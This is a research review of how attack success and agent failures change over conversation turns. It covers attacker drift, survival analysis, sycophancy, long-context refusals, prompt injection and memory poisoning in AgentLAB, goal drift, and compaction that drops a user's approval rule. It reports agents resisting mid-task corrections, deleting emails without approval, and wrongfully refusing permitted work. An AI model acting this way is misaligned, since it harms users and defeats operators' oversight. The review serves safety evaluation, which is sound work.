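Here $v_j$ is the judge's score at turn $j$ of the original conversation, $\tilde{v}_{j,k}$ is the score after replaying only the last $k$ messages, and $\epsilon$ is the largest loss the researchers accept. If the last two messages of a five-turn attack are enough, the effective horizon is 2, or 40% of the original.

In 111 successful five-turn attacks, the effective horizon averaged 51% of the attacker's messages. In two-turn attacks, it can only be 50% or 100%, and it averaged 68% and 73% for two attack methods. More than half of those two-turn attacks therefore worked with the final message alone.

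The figure of one half is not a reliable estimate of how much history an attack needs, because a single replay can succeed or fail by luck. Wei and colleagues note that repeated replays would give more robust estimates. Suppose that every replay of a five-turn attack had a 20% chance of success, however many of the messages it used. The early messages would then contribute nothing, but the shortest successful replay would still contain 51% of the messages on average, matching the measured value. The finding that many early messages are dispensable is therefore better supported than the exact proportion.

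Even when an attack can be replayed without the target's early replies, the attacker may have needed them to work out what to write later. Wei and colleagues distinguish between recovering an attack and discovering it. They also found that a long history of failed attempts hindered an attacker's further attempts.

The longest conversations in these measurements had five turns, well before the point where Owiredu-Ashley saw drift. If the result holds in longer conversations, an attacker could succeed late in one after pursuing its objective for only a few consecutive turns. But once the attacker has permanently switched to small talk, any further turns add nothing to the test.

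### Human attackers

People seem much less likely than automated attackers to drift from their objective. Someone hired to get a phishing email from a chatbot won't forget the task and start thanking the chatbot for its insights, though they may get bored, tired or upset by the material. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for keeping people in this work and designing the automation around them because of their well-being and expertise.

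The main obstacle to manual testing is the time and money it takes. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes it as slow, expensive and hard to scale. Salmani and Lewis's experiment included 15,000 long conversations of 51 turns each. At two minutes per message, a person would need about 25,000 hours to write the attacker's side, or more than 13 years of full-time work. Owiredu-Ashley's 15 automated conversations took 65 minutes in all.

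Studies that compare the success rates of people and automated attackers have mixed results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while human participants succeeded in all of them, though a case counted as a human success if anyone in a large group succeeded. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated approaches did better on most of its challenges, though people sometimes did better on those that required creative reasoning. People and programs differ in skill, number of attempts and money spent, so these results can't show how much people benefit from keeping to the goal more steadily. A more useful comparison would give human and automated attackers the same target and the same number of turns, and record at each turn whether the attacker was still asking for the harmful content.

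### Whether stronger attackers still drift

Many tests use attackers that are much weaker than their targets. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026) ran 450 conversations of 15 turns with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small non-reasoning model, as the only attacker. Using one attacker makes the comparison between targets fairer, but the results are weak evidence of how the targets would fare against a stronger one. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A new target can therefore look safe against an old attacker even if the attacker never drifts from its objective.

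Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested stronger attackers. Four reasoning models each tried to obtain harmful answers from nine targets, using 70 requests and conversations of ten turns. Judge models scored every reply for harm, up to a maximum of 5. The second column gives the share of requests on which the attacker reached that maximum with at least one target:

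| Attacker | Requests that reached the maximum | Average harm score per turn | What the attacker typically did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | Stopped after a success, sometimes by refusing to go on |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 | Kept asking for more |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 | Thanked the target after a success and stopped |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 | Revealed its plan, or began to defend against the attack |

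Grok 3 Mini was able to pursue a harmful objective for ten turns without special training. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped because they had achieved their objective, not because they had drifted from it. This can still make results misleading if a test continues after the first unsafe reply, since the target's later replies become less harmful only because the attacker has stopped asking for more. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds after recognising that the attack had worked.

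Qwen3 235B comes closest to the drift that Owiredu-Ashley described. It often misread its objective and tried to prevent the attack it was supposed to carry out. Yet it completed 72.6% of the long booking tasks without any memory aid, so it can keep to a complicated goal when the goal is harmless. Its failure as an attacker probably comes from a conflict between the harmful role and its training rather than from poor memory.

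Reasoning doesn't fully explain the differences either. Hagendorff and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker. Only four of 900 replies reached the maximum score, and the average was 0.89. That average is far below those of the three successful reasoning models but above Qwen3 235B's, though DeepSeek-V3 was tested on only a subset of the requests.

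Drift therefore probably has more than one cause, and better models may not fix all of them. Losing track of progress is likely to be temporary, at least in tasks of this length. Larger models do it much less, and a good record of progress raised the largest model's completion rate on the booking tasks from 85% to 97%. Reluctance to play the attacker may last longer, because developers want their models to refuse harmful work, and better safety training could make a model a worse attacker. Testers can avoid this reluctance by training a model specifically to attack, as Owiredu-Ashley did, but that model still drifted.

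The stronger attackers also had only ten turns, so they never reached the length at which the drift appeared. No published test appears to have run a leading late-2026 model as the attacker for 30 or more turns and checked at each turn whether it was still pursuing its objective.

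## Whether risk rises, levels off or falls over the turns

Measured risk rises over the turns in some tests, levels off in others and occasionally falls. It can fall because the target is recovering, because the conversations most likely to fail have already ended, or because the attacker has stopped asking. In the published tests, first failures come mostly in the first few turns, and most of the later declines have an explanation other than recovery, though at least one target seems to have become safer under pressure.

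### Hazard and survival

Let $T$ be the turn at which a conversation's first unsafe reply comes. The hazard at turn $t$ is the chance that this happens at turn $t$, if it has not happened before:

$$h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \geq t)$$

Survival, $S(t)$, is the chance that a conversation still has no unsafe reply after turn $t$. To get that far it has to pass every turn, so the chances multiply:

$$S(t) = \Pr(T > t) = (1-h(1)) \times (1-h(2)) \times \dots \times (1-h(t))$$

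With hazards of 20%, 10% and 5% at the first three turns, survival after turn 3 is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 68.4%. The attack success rate is the remaining 31.6%.

*SaFeR-Steer* applies this method to conversations of up to ten turns with models that process images. At each turn, it divides the number of new failures by the number of conversations still at risk, then multiplies the results as above. Medical researchers use the same procedure, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, to follow patients after treatment. A conversation that stays safe through turn 10 counts as censored, meaning its first failure would have come later or not at all. On some test sets, survival quickly fell below 50% for models without the extra safety training.

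The attack success rate after $t$ turns is $1 - S(t)$. Each further turn multiplies survival by a number no larger than 1, which is why the success rate can't fall as turns are added. *SPINE* (2026), which tests how long models hold a correct position against a user who keeps disagreeing, measured collapse rates at five-turn intervals and found that they rose for every model. If a collapsed conversation stays in the count, no other result was possible. (Tests such as SafeMT, which build separate dialogues for each length, are an exception, because their longer dialogues don't continue the shorter ones.)

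Two other curves, the hazard and the share of unsafe replies at each turn, can fall after rising. A tester can measure that share only by letting conversations continue after they fail.

### A hazard that falls although no model changes

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Half of a tester's conversations have a hazard of 40% at every turn, perhaps because the request is one the target barely guards against. The other half have a hazard of 1% at every turn. The tester can't tell the two groups apart and calculates one hazard for all conversations still running:

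| Turn | Share of running conversations that are vulnerable | Pooled hazard | Attack success rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 38% | 15.7% | 33.0% |
| 3 | 27% | 11.5% | 40.7% |
| 4 | 18% | 8.1% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 12% | 5.6% | 48.6% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.4% | 54.5% |

The pooled hazard falls by almost three quarters in five turns, even though the vulnerability of each remaining conversation does not change. The more vulnerable conversations fail early and drop out of the calculation, leaving the more resistant ones. The success rate levels off just above 50% for the same reason.

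Real tests mix conversations that differ this much. In Sheoran and Hao's test of insistent patients, GPT-4.1-mini's first answer was unsafe for 6.1% of requests in the harmful-advice category and 69.7% in the misdiagnosis category. Any hazard calculated across such categories will tend to start high and fall, regardless of what happens inside the target.

### Why successful attacks are usually short

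The largest set of conversations from which a hazard can be calculated comes from *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a search for early warning signs of attacks. The researchers ran 7,525 automated, gradually escalating attacks against four openly available models. Each attack stopped at its first success or after eight turns, and the attacker could take back a refused exchange up to twice. Overall, 69.6% succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average.

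The study doesn't report a hazard, but 2,926 attacks lasted at least six turns, and 21.9% of these eventually succeeded. That is enough to calculate an average for the early and late turns:

| Turns | Attacks running at the start | Successes | Average hazard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 7,525 | 4,599 | 17% |
| 6 to 8 | 2,926 | about 641 | 8% |

The hazard more than halved. Differences between the four targets explain little of the drop, although the success rate ranged from 48% against GPT-OSS-120B to 81% against Qwen 2.5 7B. If each target's hazard had stayed constant at the level that produces its actual success rate after eight turns, the pooled hazard would have dropped only from about 14% to 13%.

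Differences between individual attacks could explain much more. For example, the same two hazards would result if 26% of the attacks had no chance of succeeding and the rest had a constant hazard of 29% per turn. Successful attacks would then take 2.9 turns on average, slightly fewer than the measured 3.3. So the data fit reasonably well with targets whose resistance never changed. They also fit with targets that became more resistant, or with the attacker, a small model with 8 billion parameters, running out of ideas.

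Another result suggests that successful and failed attacks did differ from early on. Ozmen and Majumdar took the attacks that lasted at least six turns and trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from the first two turns alone. Given one attack that later succeeded and one that failed, the classifier ranked the successful one higher about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal was weak, but it appeared before the attacker had applied most of the pressure.

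Their study also shows that a stopping rule can badly mislead. The same kind of classifier ranked the pair correctly 99% of the time when given complete conversations, almost entirely because successful attacks are shorter. Failed attacks always use all eight turns, so every attack that ended sooner was a success. Someone sorting these conversations by length might wrongly conclude that long conversations protect the target. After Ozmen and Majumdar cut all the conversations to six turns, the classifier ranked the pair correctly only 65% to 70% of the time.

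In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) varied the number of turns allowed per attack. Success against five models rose with the turn budget and levelled off at three to five turns. Such a curve can flatten even if the hazard, the chance that a model fails on a given turn after holding out until then, stays constant. With a constant hazard of 30%, the success rate would be 30%, 51%, 66%, 76% and 83% after one to five turns. Each gain would be smaller than the last because fewer conversations are left to fail.

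This could explain the plateau for Qwen2.5-7B, where attacks succeeded on 78.5% of requests. It can't explain a plateau for GPT-4o (24%) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (6%), because attacks had not yet succeeded on most requests to those models. For them, a level curve means the hazard was close to zero.

Accumulated refusals are unlikely to have caused the flattening, because Yan and colleagues put the actual harmful question to the target after each turn and kept both the question and the reply out of the conversation history. The remaining requests were probably harder, or the attacker had reached its limit. When the researchers replaced their 30-billion-parameter attacker model with a 7-billion-parameter one, success against Llama-3-8B fell from 22.2% to 15.4%. The level at which a curve flattens therefore depends on the attacker as well as the target.

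### Early concessions in arguments about facts

Studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user who is wrong, find the same early peak. They deal with wrong answers rather than dangerous ones, but they measure the timing more carefully.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, challenged seven models on questions that each model had answered consistently. A simulated user argued for a different answer, with each message stronger than the one before, and the conversation ended when the model gave in. The chance that a model would give in at a given challenge, if it had not already done so, was highest at the first challenge in 55 of 56 combinations of test conditions. It was never higher at the third challenge than at the first.

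The hazard thus fell even though the later messages were worded more strongly. The researchers also tested each strength of wording separately in one-challenge conversations and found that stronger wording added little. Two explanations remain. The models may have become firmer after defending an answer once, or they may have given up their weakest answers at the first challenge. The experiment can't distinguish between these, but the second doesn't require the models to change during the conversation.

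In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), users pushed eight models towards an answer three times. Depending on the style of pressure, between 12.9% and 15.0% of conversations ended with the model endorsing that answer. In these 2,453 conversations, the lasting endorsement began with the reply to the first push in 84.0% of cases, the second in 9.3% and the third in 6.6%. A lasting endorsement therefore began at the first push in roughly 11% to 13% of all conversations, and at each of the next two in about 1%.

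These percentages aren't exact hazards because they leave out models that gave in and later reversed their answers. Still, the drop after the first push is far too steep for a constant hazard. It also fits the small safety test by Owiredu-Ashley, in which all four successes came by turn 2.

Later turns still carry risk. More than a fifth of Ozmen and Majumdar's attacks that reached turn 6 succeeded in the last three turns.

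### Averages over the few conversations that remain

Risk estimates for late turns often come from a small and unusual group of conversations. *LLaVAShield* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) analysed 756 dialogues with images, in which an automated attacker tried to get harmful replies from GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-VL-72B. After each reply, a judge model scored the risk from 1 to 5. The average score rose over the early turns, but after turn 6 it fluctuated and sometimes fell.

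Three features of the data make it less likely that this shows the target recovering late in the conversation. A dialogue ended once its score reached a set threshold, so the average at turn 7 covers only dialogues that had avoided a serious failure for six turns. There were few of these, since the 756 dialogues averaged fewer than four turns each (2,922 in total). The researchers had also kept only dialogues that they classified as unsafe, which removed the most resistant conversations from every point on the curve.

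The scoring makes it even less likely that the models really recovered. The judge rated the accumulated risk of all replies so far, and a harmless reply at turn 7 doesn't remove harmful content given at turn 5. A lower average must therefore come from a different mix of dialogues or from inconsistent scoring. Huang and colleagues call the late estimates unreliable and suggest that the models' safeguards react differently to different harmful aims, which is also a difference between conversations.

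*A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found that the median severity of harmful output from image generators peaked at the sixth step and then declined. However, a language model judged the severity, and runs stopped early once severity levelled off or fell.

### A peak produced by attacker drift

Attacker drift can also bend a curve downwards, even in a test that never stops early. In this second invented example, 10% of the remaining attackers abandon their objective at every turn, so the share still on task at turn $t$ is $0.9^t$. The target gets steadily weaker, and the chance that it yields to an attacker who is still asking is $0.02t$. The measured success per turn is the product of the two:

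| Turn | Attackers still on task | Chance that the target yields | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 59% | 10% | 5.9% |
| 9 | 39% | 18% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 35% | 20% | 7.0% |
| 15 | 21% | 30% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 12% | 40% | 4.9% |

Success peaks at turns 9 and 10 and then declines, even though the target is twice as weak at turn 20 as at turn 10. The timing of the peak depends only on how quickly attackers give up. The peak would come at turns 19 and 20 if 5% of them gave up at each turn, and at turns 4 and 5 if 20% did. If the target weakened twice as fast, the peak would be twice as high but come at the same turns.

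A tester who finds that attack success peaks mid-conversation may have measured how long attackers keep trying. To rule this out, the tester has to calculate the success rate using only the turns where the attacker is still pursuing the objective.

Drift is probably not the main reason the attacks by Yan and colleagues or by Ozmen and Majumdar levelled off early. Those conversations ended after five or eight turns, well before the 15 or so at which Owiredu-Ashley saw drift. Small attacker models may drift sooner, though.

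### What happens after a first failure

Tests that stop at the first success can't show whether a target recovers. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, therefore kept asking harmful questions after an attack in the first turn. For two older models, they followed the conversations up to turn 5. The table gives the share of questions that drew a harmful answer:

| Target | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
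|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.75% | 78.32% | 80.23% | 67.09% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.19% | 80.29% | 79.32% | 78.33% |

Much of the apparent jump in risk between turns 2 and 3, which is more than 20-fold, may be another selection effect, this time one that raises the curve. The researchers describe the later figures as what happens once a model has answered at turn 2. If that is right, the first column covers all conversations, and the others cover only the 3% to 4% in which the model failed at turn 2 after either failing or refusing at turn 1.

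Among conversations that had failed, about four in five failed again at the next turn. This rate hardly changed from turn 3 to turn 4, and it dropped at turn 5 in only one of the two models. The targets rarely recovered without help, perhaps because their earlier answers made another failure more likely, or because the first attack had worked unusually well in those conversations.

Models sometimes refused the first attack but then answered an unrelated harmful question. Across 15 models, this happened in about 9% to 11% of cases on average, depending on the attack method.

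*When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* covers more turns. Its 450 conversations all ran for 15 turns, whether or not the target had failed, so early stopping can't have shaped the curves. The targets were three small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they reply. Each received one of five system prompts, some of which said that people were watching and others that the channel was private. Three judge models labelled the reasoning and the visible reply separately.

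With the neutral system prompt, 13% of Phi-4-Reasoning-Mini's visible replies were unsafe, compared with 32% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's and 51% of Qwen-4B-Thinking's. Safety followed no common pattern over the turns. DeepSeek-R1-7B stayed mostly safe with a prompt that promised privacy. Qwen-4B-Thinking moved back and forth between safe and unsafe with a prompt that said people were watching. With a prompt that described the user as a paying customer whose conversations nobody monitored, Qwen-4B-Thinking started out safer and steadily got worse.

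The attacker, objective and number of turns were the same in all these cases, yet a different system prompt changed one model's curve from unsteady to declining. This makes a general law about risk per turn unlikely. But each combination of model and prompt had only 30 conversations, so a rate of 50% at a single turn has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, and some of the fluctuation may be chance.

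Qwen-4B-Thinking sometimes gave an unsafe reply and then repeated it for the rest of the conversation. These repeats keep the share of unsafe replies high even if no new conversations fail. The same thing may have happened in Salmani and Lewis's long conversations.

If these curves show safety improving late, the cause could be the attacker drifting from its objective rather than the target recovering. The attacker was always Mistral-7B, a small model, with instructions never to agree with the target. The judges labelled only the target's text, and nobody measured whether the attacker followed its instructions for all 15 turns. A late decline in safety is more convincing, because an attacker that loses its objective should make the target look safer.

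### The effect of different messages

Many tests send a different type of message at each turn, and a curve can then follow the messages more than the length of the conversation. The clearest case is *MedPRESS* (2026), in which a simulated patient puts pressure on medical advice in a fixed order:

| Patient's message | Unsafe agreement |
|---|---|
| Initial question | 5.9% |
| Appeal to personal experience | 58.5% |
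| Appeal to what other people do or think | 39.0% |
| Appeal to outside evidence | 73.4% |
| Direct challenge | 75.7% |

Unsafe agreement drops by almost 20 points at the third message because more replies took no clear position. At that point, 46.3% of replies were noncommittal. Safe replies also became less common, falling from 19.9% one turn earlier to 14.7%, if every reply that was neither unsafe nor noncommittal counts as safe.

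The opposite pattern, a late rise in risk, can have a similar cause. *SafeDialBench* (2025) reports safety scores that stay stable for three or four turns and then fall sharply. It compares this to a phase transition, in which each harmless turn moves the model closer to a threshold. But if the opening turns are harmless, the model has little opportunity to fail in them, so the scores may fall only because the dialogues have reached their harmful request.

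A tester could separate the effect of turn number from the effect of message type by sending the same set of messages in random order. If the third turn were still safer than the second, the type of message could not explain the difference.

### Which declines are real recovery

A decline in risk is good evidence of recovery if the test follows the same conversations past their first failure, the user keeps asking for the harmful content, and the later messages are as hard to resist as the earlier ones. Few published curves meet all three conditions, but some come close.

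The three-turn medical test by Jamil and Schmitt meets the first two because every conversation ran to the end and the researchers wrote the follow-up questions in advance, so no attacker could drift. The share of unsafe replies fell by about 10 percentage points between turns 2 and 3. Since 224 conversations failed for the first time at turn 3, at least 620 others must have had an unsafe reply at turn 2 but not at turn 3. Of these, 495 returned to a fully safe reply.

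These targets gave safer replies, but they may not have become more careful. The unsafe share at turn 2 depended heavily on the type of follow-up question, ranging from 21.5% after questions about getting hold of a drug to 79.9% after questions that compared the user with other people. A conversation could therefore improve simply because it moved from a difficult question to an easier one. Replies also vary by chance, so some conversations that failed at turn 2 would have passed on a rerun of the same turn.

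Changes in the user's message drove some of the reversals in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. In conversations where the user's mood changed, about half of the concessions made at turn 2 or 3 had disappeared by turn 4 (56.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 55.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 48.3% for Grok 4.3). On questions of personal choice, Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's preferred option in 85% of cases while the user was joyful, but in only 30% one turn later, when the user had turned to despair. When the user was in despair from the start, the rate at that same turn was 72%.

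A current model can therefore reverse a concession it made earlier in the conversation. In these reversals, though, the model was reacting to a new situation, so they don't show that models regain their resistance while the pressure stays the same. *SPINE* offers a little evidence for recovery under continuing pressure. Models that resisted the user better overall were also more likely to return to the correct position after partly giving in. This is weaker evidence about models that had abandoned their position completely.

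Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Sheoran and Hao's test is still the best example of a target that becomes safer, as its unsafe replies became rarer at every turn. The decline was measured as a share of all conversations, so selection can't explain it, and four turns leave little time for drift. The same attacker model also remained effective against GPT-4.1-mini to the end. Most importantly, Claude increasingly pointed out the manipulation, which suggests a change in how it responded to the user. However, the attacker wrote new messages for each target, so its requests to Claude may have become milder after several refusals. The test didn't score the attacker's messages separately, so it can't rule this out.

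## Agents that work with long histories

An agent is a language model that uses tools. It runs a command or opens a page, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours. Each action with its result is one step, and a single user message can set off hundreds of steps. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded research sessions of about 100,000 tokens as test material. These sessions averaged about 310 entries, only one of which the user had written. In ordinary chats joined together to the same length, the user had written half the entries.

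Almost everything an agent reads is therefore tool output and its own earlier work, and there is more of it than in a chat. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that single runs on long programming and research tasks produce several hundred thousand tokens on average. At that length, dilution of attention could become a serious problem even in the simple calculation given earlier.

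An agent's unsafe step can directly delete files or send money, whereas a person can ignore a chat model's unsafe reply. The attacker also doesn't have to be the user, because a web page or email that the agent opens can contain harmful instructions.

### Refusals in long contexts

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured how agents' refusals change with the length of the context. They used AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks with simulated tools, in its easiest version, which gives the agent step-by-step instructions. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of filler before or after the task. The filler was random tokens, fiction, articles on a related subject or descriptions of other tasks. These are the results for random tokens placed after the task:

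| Agent | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 40% or 10% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

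The paper's abstract puts Grok 4 Fast's final refusal rate at about 10%, but the results section describes a fall by half, which would leave about 40%.

As its refusals fell, Grok 4 Fast also stopped completing the harmful tasks, which suggests that it had lost track of its work. The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals may also be a malfunction, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 completed somewhat more of the harmful work as the filler grew, and only up to 50,000 tokens. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that length alone makes agents more harmful, but it does show that refusal rates measured on short inputs can rise or fall on long ones.

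Some refusals came late, after the agent had used a tool. The share of late refusals grew as histories grew longer, especially for Grok 4 Fast. An agent that refuses at its fifth step may already have collected the information the harmful task required.

Earlier tests on long documents would have missed most of these changes. LongSafety (2025), which Hadeliya and colleagues cite, used inputs of about 5,000 tokens. At that length, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals had not begun to rise, and Grok 4 Fast's were only starting to fall.

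Filler is a poor substitute for an agent's real history, however, because it contains no decisions the agent has made and no half-finished task to continue.

### Attacks spread over many turns

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested agents with real sequences of actions. Their benchmark has 644 harmful tasks in 28 simulated environments, such as an online shop or an office with email and a calendar. In two of its five types of attack, the attacker is the user. In the other three, the attacker can only plant text where the agent will read it. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against three of the six agents:

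| What the attacker does | Turn limit | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades the agent over several messages | 7 | 27% | 60% | 78% |
| Requests harmless-looking steps that add up to harm | 20 | 73% | 95% | 96% |
| Plants text that gradually changes the agent's goal | 15 | 5% | 74% | 92% |
| Plants text that adds a harmful task | 5 | 0% | 22% | 93% |
| Plants false entries in the agent's memory | 12 | 39% | 51% | 48% |

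The average is 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 60% for GPT-5.1 and 82% for Qwen 3. (The paper prints 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but that doesn't match its own five rates.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted most attacks well but failed on 73% of the tasks that were split into harmless-looking steps. No single step gives the agent a reason to refuse, so it can recognise the harm only by using its long history to connect the current step with earlier ones. It failed on these tasks because it didn't make that connection.

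Jiang and colleagues also compared planted text spread over several turns with a single planted message. The longer attack raised the success rate from 2% to 22% on GPT-5.1 and from 63% to 80% on GPT-4o, but only from 41% to 43% on Gemini 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both completely. The single message was a standard text, while the longer attack adapted to each agent, so the difference can't be attributed to length alone.

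*BLINDSPOT* also counts how often an agent refuses something it is allowed to do. It ran 13 models through 35 scenarios in areas such as finance and software operations, with conversations that averaged 14.7 turns. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a sales report and later want customer records sent outside the company. Six of the models are shown here, with the share of unsafe outcomes at four turn budgets:

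| Agent | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | No shortened budget | Wrongful refusals | Permitted tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% | 30% | 69% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 33% | 61% |

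The unsafe share would rise with the turn budget even if no agent became more likely to fail as the conversation continued. Assuming the full conversations lasted about 15 turns, Mistral Large 3's hazard, or its chance of failing at a given turn if it hadn't failed earlier, fell from 18% at the first turn to about 7% per turn over the next three, 5% over the following four and 3% after that. A mixture of easy and hard scenarios would produce the same decline. Claude Opus 4.6's hazard stayed near 0.3% per turn, although rounding makes that figure rough. Half of its failures came after turn 8, and a one-turn test would have found none.

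BLINDSPOT also reports that none of its 16 failed conversations failed in the first four turns, and that it took until turn 11 for half of them to fail. In the larger dataset from the budget comparison, about half of the failures across all 13 models had happened by turn 4, which contradicts the claim that failures mostly come late.

The last two columns show that refusing more often doesn't make an agent safer. Mistral Large 3 had the highest rates of both unsafe outcomes and wrongful refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 had fewer unsafe outcomes than Llama-3.3-70B, but it completed only 72% of the permitted tasks, compared with Llama's 97%.

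GPT-4o failed on 23% of the tested combinations of scenario and attack in a single run, and on 42% in at least one of five runs. If every combination had been equally likely to fail, about 73% would have failed at least once in five runs. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain combinations, so a tester learns more from adding new scenarios than from repeating the same ones.

### Keeping to a plan for 20 steps

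*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied survival analysis to agents that nobody was attacking. Its test is based on the marshmallow experiment from child psychology. At each of 20 steps, the agent can wait or take one marshmallow, which ends the run. If it waits to the end, it gets two.

The researchers ran the test 84,540 times with eight models, most of them small or old. About 6% of runs ended at the first step and 82% lasted to the end, so the chance that an ongoing run would end at any later step averaged only about 0.7%. Much of this early peak could come from differences between runs, because the researchers gave the agents different personas. An agent playing a child had almost nine times the odds of taking the marshmallow at a given step as one playing an adult.

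The hazard curves differed by model. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly constant hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had a second peak late in the run. Pooling runs with different constant hazards can only make the overall hazard fall over time, so a late rise means that the hazard increased within at least some runs.

The step number, which the agent could see, may have caused the change, rather than the length of its history. The agents' stated reasons for giving in also shifted, from craving in early steps towards fatigue and weighing trade-offs in later ones. Models don't get tired, and the researchers think the agents were probably reproducing the way people write about waiting.

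These figures don't directly measure safety, because taking the marshmallow breaks no rule. But the late peaks show that an agent can become less reliable even after keeping to its plan for ten steps.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's departure from the goal in its system prompt over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received news articles and emails from coworkers that argued for the other goal but never instructed it to change course.

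The score compares the run with a baseline run without this pressure:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal, in the baseline run ($b$) and under pressure ($e$). If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2.

All four models, which date from 2024, drifted from their goals. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift in every model. With additional supporting software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, so a long history full of contrary arguments is not enough to make an agent drift.

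Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed practically no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had an older model, GPT-4o-mini, run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and gave the newer models its complete history to continue from. The system prompt still stated the original goal.

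Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. The history was about as long as the one these models had handled without trouble, so the other agent's bad decisions in it mattered more than its length. In the results on refusals, the content of earlier turns also mattered more than their number.

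An agent's own good decisions can cause the same problem when the goal changes. In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. An operator who corrects an agent's instructions mid-task therefore can't assume that the agent will follow the correction.

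Each setting had only ten runs, all in one simulated fund. Menon and colleagues also tried a hospital emergency room, where an inherited history had a considerably different effect.

### How compaction can erase a rule

In these experiments, the goal stayed in the system prompt throughout. A rule that the user states once in conversation has less protection, because the software may remove that message when the history gets too long. The process works like this:

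1. The user asks the agent to suggest which emails to delete, and tells it not to act until the user approves.
2. The agent opens hundreds of emails. All their text enters the history, and the rule is now one sentence among 100,000 tokens.
3. The history reaches a set limit, and the software asks a model to summarise the work so far.
4. The summary records the task, the progress and the next step, which is to clear out promotional emails. It leaves out the need for approval.
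5. The software discards the old history and starts a new one with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
6. The agent reads that its task is to clear out emails, and deletes them.

By the last step, the rule is no longer in the agent's input and nothing there indicates that one is missing, so the agent isn't ignoring the rule.

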